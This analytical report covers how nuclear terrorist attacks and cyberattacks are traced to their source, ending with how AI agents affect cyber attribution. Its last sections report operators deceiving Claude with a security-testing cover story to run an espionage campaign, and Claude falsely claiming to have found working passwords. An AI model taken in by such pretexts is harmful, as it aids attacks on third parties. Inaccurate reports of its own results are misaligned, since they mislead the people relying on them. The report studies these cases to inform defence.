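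Theft is a harder problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that a deliberate handoff is very unlikely, but thinks terrorists could more plausibly steal highly enriched uranium and build a crude bomb themselves. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of it in 2013, and a bomb needs only a few dozen. Leah adds that an individual might supply the material. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, for example, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

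In October 2001 a CIA agent reported that al-Qaeda had smuggled a nuclear bomb stolen from Russia into New York. The report was a false alarm. If it had been true, tracing the bomb to Russia would have shown who made it but would not have identified a state sponsor, because no state would have given al-Qaeda the stolen bomb.

Lieber and Press limit their argument to deliberate transfers, but they also consider whether a guilty leader could claim that the bomb was stolen. Press imagines an adviser proposing to Iran's supreme leader that Iran give Hezbollah two bombs to use against Israel, wait for investigators to trace them, and then blame a rogue commander. Press predicts that the adviser would be hanged. A leader too cautious to attack openly would be unlikely to risk the regime's survival on its enemies' mercy.

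This explains why a guilty leader would not count on the excuse, but it does not help the victim decide whether the excuse is true, since an innocent government would say the same thing. Levi considered it "extraordinarily unlikely" that the United States could determine for certain whether a country's leaders had authorised a transfer, even if it knew exactly where the material came from. The blog reader who questioned the coding of Iran also argued that part of Pakistan's government had probably chosen to shelter Osama bin Laden, but that the United States had punished Pakistan only mildly.

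A guilty leader could also claim that the material came from another country's stockpile. Lieber and Press respond that its origin would not be hard to determine. Here they do depend on isotopes, and they seem overconfident, because the databases are incomplete and some reactors produce nearly identical plutonium.

### Leaders may not wait for the laboratory

A victim's leaders may retaliate before the forensic results arrive. *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics* (Baxter, 2015), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated how often this would happen. Baxter selected attacks between 1990 and 2004 that killed at least 50 people or injured more than 100, then used a separate database of world events to find the date on which the government used force against the group responsible or arrested its members. Baxter left out attacks that drew a response the same day, since these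 suggested an armed conflict already under way.

Across 263 attacks, governments took 22 days on average to respond. The median was 12 days, and 80% of responses came within 30 days. Baxter expected useful forensic conclusions to take 21 to 90 days, and called 21 days optimistic because that estimate was based on procedures for material that had not exploded.

These figures probably exaggerate how quickly a government would attack a foreign sponsor. An arrest counts as retaliation, and police can arrest a local militant much sooner than a government can prepare for war. In a long insurgency, the next battle might have happened even without the attack. Two of Baxter's other examples are closer to the case of a foreign sponsor. The United States bombed Libya ten days after a bombing at a discotheque, and went to war in Afghanistan about three weeks after the September 11 attacks. On Baxter's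 estimates, a full forensic analysis would probably have taken too long to inform either decision.

Baxter also found that governments knew who the attackers were in 85% of the conventional attacks but only 37% of the chemical, biological and radiological ones. If that gap is real, Lieber and Press cannot safely generalise from conventional bombings to nuclear ones. But the 37% figure is based on 54 attacks, which is surprisingly many for weapons that terrorists have rarely used on such a scale. Some of the attacks may be in the wrong category, so the comparison deserves little weight.

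Lieber and Press wrote before Baxter, but their emphasis on intelligence answers part of the objection. Investigators blamed al-Qaeda for the September 11 attacks within days, without isotopic evidence. Laboratories can also help before they finish their analysis, and Baxter agrees that they can rule countries out. But leaders may not wait even for that. In the 34 chemical, biological and radiological cases without a known attacker, governments took forceful action anyway. After a nuclear attack, the same impatience could lead to war with the wrong country.

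### Striking back at a nuclear-armed state

Leaders might also hesitate for too long, especially if the suspected state could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press respond by asking whether lingering doubts would really stop Israel from retaliating harshly if Hezbollah destroyed an Israeli city and Israel suspected Iran of supplying the bomb.

Probably not, but Iran is an easy case because the two countries are bitter enemies and Iran would have a small arsenal at most. Pakistan, the one state that met all their criteria in 2013, had several dozen weapons by Levi's estimate. Levi also thought it implausible that the United States would attack Russia, and expected Japan and South Korea to urge restraint against North Korea because they would suffer most from a counterattack.

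The threat of retaliation can deter a leader even if he or she doubts that the victim will dare to carry it out. Suppose the leader sees a 95% chance that the victim will identify the terrorists, an 80% chance that it will then identify the sponsor, and a 50% chance that it will then retaliate. The overall chance of punishment is 38% (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5). That is enough to deter if the leader's loss from punishment would be more than about 2.6 times the gain from the attack. Losing power or being killed would easily be that great a loss. The threat is weaker if the leader expects a limited response, which is more likely if the sponsor has a nuclear arsenal.

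These calculations assume that the attacker wants to avoid retaliation. The National Academies have warned that some groups, including ISIS, seek it to start a wider war. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, American strategists in the 1950s had a similar fear that a small nuclear power, by which they meant China, might provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and emerge as the least damaged of the three. A short list of suspects helps such an attacker, because the victim is already inclined to blame one of them.

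### Levi's case for threatening only North Korea

In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold North Korea "accountable" for transferring nuclear weapons or material. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state that supported or enabled terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Levi, then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thought the original threat made sense but the extension was a mistake.

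North Korea was the exception because only its leaders might deliberately transfer a bomb if they didn't fear retaliation. International inspections had also made the United States relatively good at recognising North Korean material. Levi advised the United States to say openly that it might retaliate on strong but imperfect evidence, because if it promised to act only when certain, North Korea could reasonably expect never to face retaliation.

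Levi would also have held North Korea responsible whether or not its leaders had approved the transfer, since otherwise they could always claim that someone had stolen the material. This policy could punish leaders for a theft they did not want. Levi thought the risk tolerable because the regime kept tight control of its weapons and could avoid further attacks by improving security.

Levi argued that the United States should limit its retaliation to conventional strikes on military and industrial targets and stop short of overthrowing the regime. A second bomb might be on its way to another city, and North Korean leaders who expected to die anyway would have no reason to help find it. He thought they should also expect a lighter punishment if they helped to stop an attack. Litwak, a former White House official, preferred to warn that a deliberate transfer could lead the United States to remove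 the regime by non-nuclear means. This harsher threat is more frightening before an attack, but carrying it out would remove the leaders' incentive to cooperate.

Levi wanted the United States to agree standards of evidence in advance with South Korea, Japan and China. He also wanted it to trace even small quantities of smuggled material and publish the results, because he thought a record of real successes would impress foreign leaders more than announcements about new technology. Michael Miller had similarly concluded in *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence* that attribution technology was well developed but would deter little unless governments publicised it better and let other countries help assess the evidence.

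Lieber and Press go further and want officials to stop playing down America's ability to trace an attack. Levi was more cautious about boasting. He argued that if voters believed the government could always identify the source, they would press the president to retaliate before anyone knew who was responsible.

### Punishing states for careless security

Some writers want to threaten careless governments as well as those that deliberately arm terrorists. Gallucci (2006), in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, calls this "expanded deterrence". He argues that terrorists who are willing to die may be impossible to deter, so the United States should threaten the states that might transfer nuclear material to them or let it leak. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine", under which a state that failed to secure its material would face retaliation if terrorists used it.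 It compares this to the law on giving a gun to a child, which makes the owner liable for the harm the child does with it.

A practical advantage of the doctrine is that the victim does not need to prove intent, only to know whose material was in the bomb, which forensics may be able to determine. The doctrine also gives governments a reason to spend money on guards, locks and inventories before anything goes missing.

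In MIT Technology Review's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008), Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defense, suggested that financial reparations might be more realistic than military retaliation, even for states that knowingly let terrorists obtain material. A threat of nuclear retaliation against Russia, for example, would not be credible. Allison also suggested that countries could form an alliance with common security standards and a shared library of samples. If thieves stole material from a member that had met the standards, the others would judge that member less negligent.

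Levi rejected threatening states with retaliation for negligence in guarding their nuclear material. Russia and Pakistan already had violent enemies at home, so the prospect of a nuclear explosion in Moscow or Islamabad was a far stronger reason to guard their material than anything the United States might do to them. A threat could also make them less willing to accept help securing it, because American experts who visited a site might learn the isotopic signature of its material, which the United States could later use to justify an attack.

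Levi's strongest argument concerns what happens after a theft. A government that discovers a bomb is missing should ask for help immediately, but by doing so it identifies itself as the source. Let s be the chance of an attack if it stays silent, r the smaller chance if it asks for help, and a the chance that investigators would trace the bomb without its confession. If every traced attack brings the same punishment, the government reduces its expected punishment by speaking up only when

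$$r < a \times s$$

Suppose a government's silence leaves a 40% chance of an attack. If investigators are 90% likely to trace the bomb, the government is better off asking for help when doing so cuts the chance of an attack below 36%. If they are only 30% likely to trace it, help has to cut that chance below 12%. A threat to punish negligence is therefore most likely to keep a government quiet when attribution is poor. Levi thought American attribution was fairly poor for Russia and Pakistan, and much better for North Korea.

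The inequality leaves out the government's fear that the stolen bomb might go off in its own capital, which would encourage it to report the theft. A potential victim could remove the problem by promising not to punish governments that report a theft, provided that other potential victims made the same promise. Levi considered threatening to punish only governments that hid a theft, but doubted anyone could prove that the right officials had known about it in time.

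Levi still wanted to hold careless governments responsible in peacetime, for instance by making sales of military equipment or nuclear technology depend on good security. Helping governments directly can also be cheap. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* puts the cost of removing and diluting one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium from Yugoslavia at about $7.5 million. Removing material is deterrence by denial, which works even if nobody can attribute an attack. Litwak credits a series of international summits with helping to reduce the number of countries holding weapons-usable material from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015.

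Part of Levi's case has weakened since 2008. Russia had ended its main nuclear security programme with the United States by 2016, so threats of retaliation had less cooperation to damage. But a Russian report of a missing bomb would still be vital, and such threats would still discourage Russia from reporting it. The official American phrase, "fully accountable", is deliberately vague about retaliation. It may frighten a careless government into improving its security, but it gives no assurance to one that has just discovered a theft.

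A nuclear attack is easier to attribute than most attacks, because few countries have the material and almost every government would help look for the culprit. But nobody has ever had to trace an anonymous nuclear explosion. Investigators' closest experience comes from seized nuclear material, which is intact and seldom needs to be traced urgently, and from conventional bombings, where they do not have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed state.

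## How are cyberattacks traced to a person, a group or a state?

After a nuclear explosion, investigators would start with nine nuclear-armed states and a limited number of stockpiles, whereas after a cyberattack they usually start with the address of a computer whose owner had nothing to do with it. They then build a case from small clues, such as reused servers, familiar code, the hours the attackers work and payments. An attacker can fake many of these. The clues often show that one group carried out several attacks, but linking the group to a government usually takes a careless mistake by one of its members or help from spies. Still, Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

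### A machine, a place or a person

In *Untangling attribution*, Clark and Landau (2010) argue that the "attribution problem" is several problems. An investigator may want to know who owns a machine, where it is, or which person is responsible for what it did.

Data crosses the internet in small packets, each marked with the numerical addresses (IP addresses) of its sender and destination. A sender can forge the return address, and in one experiment nearly a third of internet customers could do so undetected. But replies then go to the forged address, so forgery is useful mainly for flooding a victim with junk traffic. A thief who wants to receive stolen files needs a working address. Commercial services claim to place at least 99% of addresses in the right country, and an internet provider's billing records may link an address to a customer.

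However, the address may belong to a hijacked machine, like Karen's computer in Lin's example. Investigators then have to work backwards one machine at a time, often with help from foreign police, and there is anecdotal evidence that attackers choose countries where the police are unlikely to help. Clark and Landau rejected a popular proposal to give every packet a "license plate" that identifies a person, because packets sent from a hijacked computer would identify its owner instead of the attacker.

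Even a correct IP address is only a lead. An FBI agent said, "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person". Prosecutors prefer to show a jury what the police found in a search or where the money went.

### What a forger would have to do

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) reviews the clues that investigators collect and classifies working hours and language as easy to fake. One can judge the other clues by asking what a forger would have to do to fake them.

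| Clue | What it can reveal | What a convincing fake requires |
|---|---|---|
| Language in the code | The programmers' mother tongue | A few foreign words and a changed computer setting |
| Working hours | The attackers' time zone | A timer for one attack, night shifts for a long campaign |
| Code | A link to earlier attacks | A copy of the other group's program |
| Servers and addresses | A link to earlier attacks, sometimes a location | Control of machines that the other group has used |
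| Choice of targets | The motive | Attacking something of little use to the forger |
| Skill and preparation | Who was capable of the attack | Real skill, though a skilled attacker can pretend to be clumsy |
| Money | Who profits | Giving up some of the money |
| Intercepted messages and informants | Who gave the orders | Fooling a spy agency without knowing where it is listening |

The language used in a malicious program is weak evidence of who wrote it. In 2014 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, exposed a spying program called Careto, which had Spanish slang in its file names and a Spanish obscenity in an encryption key. The researchers thought that few non-native speakers would use such slang, but a forger would need only one Spanish-speaking colleague to supply it.

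Code is more useful for identifying an attacker when it is rare. Programmers reuse parts of old programs to save work, so shared code can point to a shared maker. Researchers were fairly certain that the makers of Stuxnet also made a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important parts that were not widely available. Much malicious code is far more common. The security company FireEye found that suppliers it called "digital quartermasters" had given several hacking groups the same software.

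Investigators can use an attack's targets to tell spies from thieves. One spying program searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which a gang stealing credit card numbers would have little reason to look for.

Investigators also depend heavily on mistakes. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to turn on Tor, a service that hides a user's address, before joining a chat that the FBI had infiltrated. In the published cases that Rid and Buchanan examined, the most convincing evidence generally came from errors or carelessness. They conclude that attackers "reliably make mistakes", but cases without mistakes are less likely to end in a published report, so their sample favours that conclusion.

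### From a string of break-ins to a government

Analysts usually group an incident with others that involve the same tools, servers and kinds of target, then name the cluster, such as APT1 (for "advanced persistent threat"). Companies and intelligence agencies use different methods to group incidents, so one company may see a single large campaign where another sees a smaller one. The name describes a pattern of behaviour, and analysts can use it for years without knowing who the attackers are.

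Investigators sometimes link an attack to a government by identifying an individual involved. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, noticed that somebody involved in a series of break-ins used the name "cpyy". Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs online, and those in a folder called "office" showed military hats and a building. Hartley matched the building to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several kinds of evidence agree, although researchers at FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical about investigating online identities.

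Governments can also use evidence that companies don't have. In 1998 American officials discovered that intruders had been stealing files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, a campaign they called Moonlight Maze. Military investigators combined the computer logs with intercepted communications and reports from informants. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. With this evidence they could attribute the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which they could not have done from the logs alone.

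The last step, from the group to its sponsor, is also where prejudice can do the most damage. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists attacked the national oil company. The investigators might assume that Iran ordered the attack, even if they had evidence only against the activists.

### Degrees of confidence

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, not a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They divide the work into three layers. Technical analysts establish how the attackers got in. Operational analysts combine this with other information to work out what kind of attacker could have run the campaign. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Certainty usually falls at each step, because a log can show how an intruder entered but rarely shows a motive.

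For this reason Rid and Buchanan want governments and companies to use words that express probability. American intelligence agencies have two scales. One describes likelihood, where "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. The other describes confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. High confidence generally requires good information from several sources, while low confidence means the information is thin or doubtful. Agencies can therefore have low confidence in a judgement that something is likely. A private company that writes "high confidence" need not follow the agencies' definition.

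Confidence can also differ between questions within the same case. In January 2017, the American agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. They had high confidence that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had leaked stolen Democratic Party documents. The CIA and FBI also had high confidence that President Putin had wanted to improve Donald Trump's chances, but the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence in that judgment.

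### Four attacks that misled somebody

Solar Sunrise was the investigation of the February 1998 intrusions that the Defense Department wrongly blamed on Iraq. The intrusions did come through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, but it was only a relay. Iraq seemed a plausible culprit because the United States was preparing for possible air strikes against it. The FBI corrected the mistake with ordinary police work. Agents obtained court orders, traced the connections back through other providers, and searched the homes of two teenagers north of San Francisco before the end of the month. Israeli police arrested the teenagers' 18-year-old mentor in March.

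Iran failed to detect Stuxnet, the worm that damaged its centrifuges. A small Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010 while helping an Iranian customer, after a later version had spread to other computers. Researchers then found traces of an early version from November 2005, almost five years before the discovery.

Once analysts had the Stuxnet program, they could narrow down the suspects by looking at the preparation it had required. Its makers had used four or five previously unreported software flaws, an unprecedented number. They also knew the detailed settings of the centrifuges at Natanz and would have needed centrifuges of the same model to test the program. Few governments could have done this. Richard Clarke, a former White House official, thought that a "team of Washington lawyers" had influenced the design, because Stuxnet checked its target so carefully before doing any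 damage. Journalists later reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built it.

The online persona Guccifer 2.0 was a false flag. In June 2016 CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for computer break-ins at the Democratic National Committee. A day later a blogger calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed sole credit, published stolen documents and soon claimed to be Romanian. When a journalist from the website Motherboard asked him questions in Romanian, he answered clumsily. One of the documents also listed its last editor in Cyrillic as Felix Edmundovich, the first name and patronymic of the founder of the Soviet secret police.

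Most specialists were not fooled, but sceptics could fairly reply that anybody can type a Russian name. Stronger evidence came two years later, when the US Justice Department charged twelve GRU officers. According to the indictment, somebody using a GRU unit's server in Moscow had searched for several odd English phrases, including "some hundred sheets", a few hours before the same phrases appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post. Those searches are much harder to dismiss than a name in a document, although the public had to rely on the government's account of them.

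The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics involved a more skilful false flag. During the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program disabled the Games' website and Wi-Fi. Early analyses pointed to different suspects, including North Korea and China. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program of the versions used to build it. The record in this program exactly matched one from an earlier North Korean program, which seemed to be especially strong evidence of North Korean involvement.

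Kaspersky's researchers then noticed that the record indicated an old set of tools, but the rest of the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when those tools were current. Somebody had copied the record from the North Korean program. About two weeks after the attack, American officials told *The Washington Post* that the GRU was responsible and had tried to make North Korea look guilty. Russia had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had banned its team from competing under the national flag over doping. The United States charged six GRU officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

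### Copying code and copying plutonium

The Olympic attackers could copy a North Korean signature because copied code is identical to the original, and they needed only a sample of the program. To imitate another country's plutonium, a forger would need a suitable reactor and a chemical plant, and nobody can change how fast plutonium-241 decays.

Published collections of malicious programs help forgers as well as investigators, whereas a reference library of plutonium samples would help investigators a great deal and forgers very little.

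Extra matching clues may add less than they seem to when an attacker could be imitating somebody else. Suppose that before examining an attack, analysts see a 30% chance that North Korea did it, a 10% chance that somebody imitated North Korea, and a 60% chance that it was an unrelated attacker. Each typical North Korean clue appears in 80% of real North Korean attacks, 10% of unrelated attacks and all good imitations. After one such clue, the chance that North Korea did it rises to 60%. After three independent clues, it is still about 60%. The extra clues have almost ruled out an unrelated attacker, but the chance of an imitation has risen from 25% to 39%. To detect an imitation, analysts need a detail the imitator got wrong or evidence the imitator couldn't control, such as an intercepted message.

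Isotopes have their own disadvantage, since measuring plutonium provides no information about the people involved, such as what an officer typed on the afternoon of an operation.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, specifically TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for a North Korean hacking campaign and the group behind it. A joint *Alert* from the Japanese National Police Agency and American agencies about an earlier theft describes TraderTraitor as part of the Lazarus Group, a larger North Korean organisation.

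Private companies had been faster. Chainalysis had named TraderTraitor by 30 October, citing transactions in the hours after the theft (*The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit*, 2026). TRM Labs reached the same conclusion "with high confidence", according to Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026). The FBI did not qualify its conclusion, announcing that North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

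The FBI published a list of the cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen money, and said the thieves were converting most of it into Ethereum. Cryptocurrencies record transactions on public ledgers called blockchains, so outsiders can check where the money went. But the ledgers don't show who controls an address, so the list alone cannot prove that the thieves were North Korean.

*It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) explains that North Korean hackers have recognisable habits in how they fund their accounts, make test payments and launder what they steal. The analysis firm Elliptic linked one of the receiving accounts to the theft of $388 million from another exchange, Bitget, earlier in 2026. To fake such a link, a thief might have to send real money to an account that somebody else controls. But the link points to North Korea only if investigators were right that North Korea was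 behind the Bitget theft.

Binance added evidence from its own systems, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). The attack began in June, and the attackers used fake job interviews and malicious software to compromise several employees' computers. They also destroyed some of their tools and traces as they went, which made the investigation harder. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year.

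The laundering evidence may be weaker than it looks. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, says that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen money to Chinese criminals for a lump sum or a percentage. After that, he says, people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work" (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). If so, a different thief who hired the same launderers could leave a similar trail. The thieves' habits before the handover, such as how they funded their accounts, are better evidence of who they were.

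North Korea's record is also evidence against it. The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from the company KelpDAO in April 2026. Chainalysis says the country caused almost 90% of the losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, but that figure almost certainly includes the Binance theft, so using it as evidence of who robbed Binance would be circular.

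North Korea denied involvement and called the accusation "a trite provocation", according to Associated Press' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (2026). The accusation is still probably right, because the financial trail, the method of entry and the group's history all fit. The public evidence is stronger on which group did it than on who in the North Korean government, if anyone, ordered this theft.

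The quickest countermeasure was to freeze the stolen money, which required knowing which accounts held it but not who had taken it. Some of the money was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers can block individual accounts. According to Chainalysis, the freezes began at 5:14 p.m. Eastern Time, less than an hour after the first transfers. The issuers and other services eventually froze about $3 billion.

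## Does AI make cyberattacks harder to trace?

AI weakens several clues that investigators have relied on, especially those from an attacker's habits, language and skill. But AI agents often produce a lot of detectable activity, and when attackers use a model that runs on a provider's computers, the provider may have a record of what they asked it to do. Tracing an attack therefore depends largely on whether such a record exists and who can obtain it. The public evidence consists mostly of cases that security companies and model providers chose to publicise, so it is a poor guide to whether investigators now trace a larger or smaller share of attacks.

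### How AI can hide an attacker

With a modern chatbot, the supposedly Romanian hacker Guccifer 2.0 could have answered the journalist's questions in fluent Romanian. AI can also remove clues about the author from computer code. Programmers have personal habits in how they name variables, structure code and write comments, but code written by a model mostly reflects the model's habits.

AI can also make code less useful for linking attacks. Researchers connected Duqu with Stuxnet because the two programs shared rare parts, but an AI agent can write new code for each victim, which leaves less to match. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, describes research by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, and concludes that this makes it harder to tie an attack to a particular group. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*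 (2026) describes a similar problem for defenders. Attackers used to keep a tool until defenders learned to recognise it, and replacing it was expensive. AI could make replacement quick and easy.

When attackers do reuse tools, many of them now use the same ones. Several freely available frameworks connect an AI model to hacking software, often so that companies can test their own defences. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used a framework called Cairn. Google's researchers also saw Cairn, along with a framework called PentAGI, in activity against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers a third framework. An analyst who finds Cairn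 in two break-ins therefore can't conclude that one group carried out both. General signs of AI use narrow the list of suspects even less. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, thinks it safe to assume that every hacking group now uses AI in some way (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

AI should also make it easier to imitate other attackers. The attackers who tried to frame North Korea for the 2018 Olympic attack got a technical detail wrong, and a model could help a forger make fewer such mistakes. None of the AI-enabled attacks described below is known to be a false flag, but this is only weak evidence that forgers aren't using AI, because a successful false flag would look like an ordinary attack by somebody else.

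Finally, AI adds to the list of suspects because it can supply some of the skill an attack requires. The sophistication of an attack like Stuxnet then rules out fewer people. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis, reports that one person in Taiwan used twelve AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. In another case, agents did in less than ten hours what would normally take people about two weeks.

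A longer list of suspects is less damaging than it sounds if the clues are good. Suppose investigators start with several equally likely suspects. Each clue fits the real culprit 80% of the time, and fits any other suspect either 10% of the time (a good clue) or 40% of the time (a poor one). If all the clues fit the real culprit and are independent of each other, the investigators' confidence in the right answer grows as follows:

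| Suspects | Quality of clues | After one clue | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Good | 67% | 94% | 99% |
| 50 | Good | 14% | 57% | 91% |
| 5 | Poor | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 50 | Poor | 4% | 8% | 14% |

With ten times as many suspects, investigators need roughly one more good clue to be about as sure as before. Poor clues are a bigger problem than extra suspects. Even with only five suspects, three poor clues help no more than one good one. If AI mainly adds new attackers, investigators can probably cope, but if it also makes different attackers' tools and habits look alike, they may struggle even with a short list of suspects.

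### The traces agents leave

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes more than ten campaigns of break-ins by AI agents that Unit 42 tracked between July and September 2026. In each one, the attackers planted a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control a server through its website, and then handed the work to an agent.

The timing of the commands made it easy to see when the agent took over from a person. According to Faisal, the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days. A longer campaign involved more than 8,000 commands over 12 days.

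In every campaign, the agents also divided their commands into sections with neat headings and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, the scripts contained notes explaining what the agent was doing and why. Agents that ran into obstacles kept trying, which leaves more for a victim to notice. One agent tried five ways of gaining greater control over a machine. Another placed web shells in more than 40 locations on a Windows server in 26 minutes.

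These traces can help a victim discover and stop a break-in, but they reveal much less about who sent the agent. Two unrelated gangs that use the same model may leave the same headings, and many attackers could type the same short instruction.

Timing could still help identify the operator. In the attacks Unit 42 studied, a person chose the objective, obtained the first access and made strategic decisions, such as telling the agent to target a payment system. If investigators can separate the person's slower commands from the agent's faster ones, they can study the person's working hours and habits.

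Targets are a less reliable clue to an attacker's motive when an AI agent chooses them. In a case Acronis investigated, the operator had told the agents not to bother their boss with questions. The agents skipped some potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, because they judged these to be outside their task. Someone who saw only the list of victims might conclude that the operator had no interest in military systems.

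In the same case, a victim's expectations could have led to the wrong suspect. Acronis traced the campaign to a lone operator in Taiwan who was presumably trying to make money, although it could not tell whether the operator had any affiliation. Many people would first have suspected China, because Taiwan's emergency services were among the targets.

### Identifying a programmer or a model from code

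Analysts can sometimes tell that AI wrote an attacker's program. In 2026 Google's researchers found that a criminal group planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) explains that the group's program had tidy, textbook-style code and comments that read like a lesson. It also gave the flaw a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google did not believe its Gemini models were involved.

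It is harder to tell which person or model wrote a program. Researchers first studied the problem with human programmers. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues (2015) trained software on entries to a programming competition. The software then matched further entries to the right one of 1,600 contestants 94% of the time, using both the structure of each program and superficial habits such as spacing.

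Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, used a program to change the style of code from competition entries without changing what the code did. The accuracy of software that identifies programmers by their style fell from more than 88% to 1%. Criminals and spies often try to fool such software, so any method that relies on style needs testing against people who are doing that.

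AI models have recognisable coding styles. For *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray and colleagues collected 32,000 programs written in C by eight models. Their software identified which of five models had written a program about 95% of the time. It distinguished between two closely related OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with almost 98% accuracy.

Identifying the model would be harder in a real investigation. The software chose from a short list of models it had been trained to recognize, whereas an attacker may use a new or modified model, combine output from several, or edit the result by hand. Even a correct identification would leave everyone who uses that model as a suspect. The result would be most useful as a lead, because if a program appears to have been written by a particular company's model, investigators know which company to ask for records.

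### What a model provider can see

A victim sees only what happens on its own network. If an AI agent breaks in, the victim may find the agent's commands and the address of the last computer they passed through. The victim can't see what the operator told the agent to do, or which other organisations the agent attacked around the same time.

When an AI agent uses a model on a provider's computers, the operator's instructions and the model's replies pass through the provider. The results of each step usually do too, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. The provider can connect all of this to an account. An open-weight model on the attacker's own machine does the same work without sending any of this information to a provider.

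| Evidence | Who may have it if a provider runs the model | Who may have it if the attacker runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Commands used against the victim | Victim, provider and operator | Victim and operator |
| Instructions to the agent | Provider and operator | Operator |
| Other targets | Provider and operator | Operator |
| Account, payment and connection details | Provider | Nobody, because the attacker needs no account |

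Provider records could make it much easier to group attacks. A provider may be able to see one account attacking several victims, without having to match the tools or servers used in each attack.

However, the account holder may not be the attacker. A criminal may have stolen the account or registered it under a false name, so the records can mislead investigators, just as traffic from a hijacked computer can. In one intrusion that Unit 42 investigated, the attackers took the master keys to the victim's AI systems in the cloud. Anyone who used those keys for another attack would appear in the provider's records as the first victim.

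### Anthropic's 2025 attribution to China

The best-known attribution by a model provider is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. It named the group behind the activity GTG-1002. During an investigation of about ten days, it closed the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

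The group had attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them. They had told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

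A victim could hardly have produced the 80% to 90% estimate or discovered the false story about a security firm, since both come from the exchange between the operator and the model. The records also showed that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that worked when they didn't, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it did not publish the evidence it used to link the accounts to the Chinese state. One security consultant complained that the company had not given defenders a single indicator of compromise or "attribution hint", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Indicators of compromise are details such as the attackers' tools and server addresses. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains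 that investigators usually publish them so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have targeted them too.

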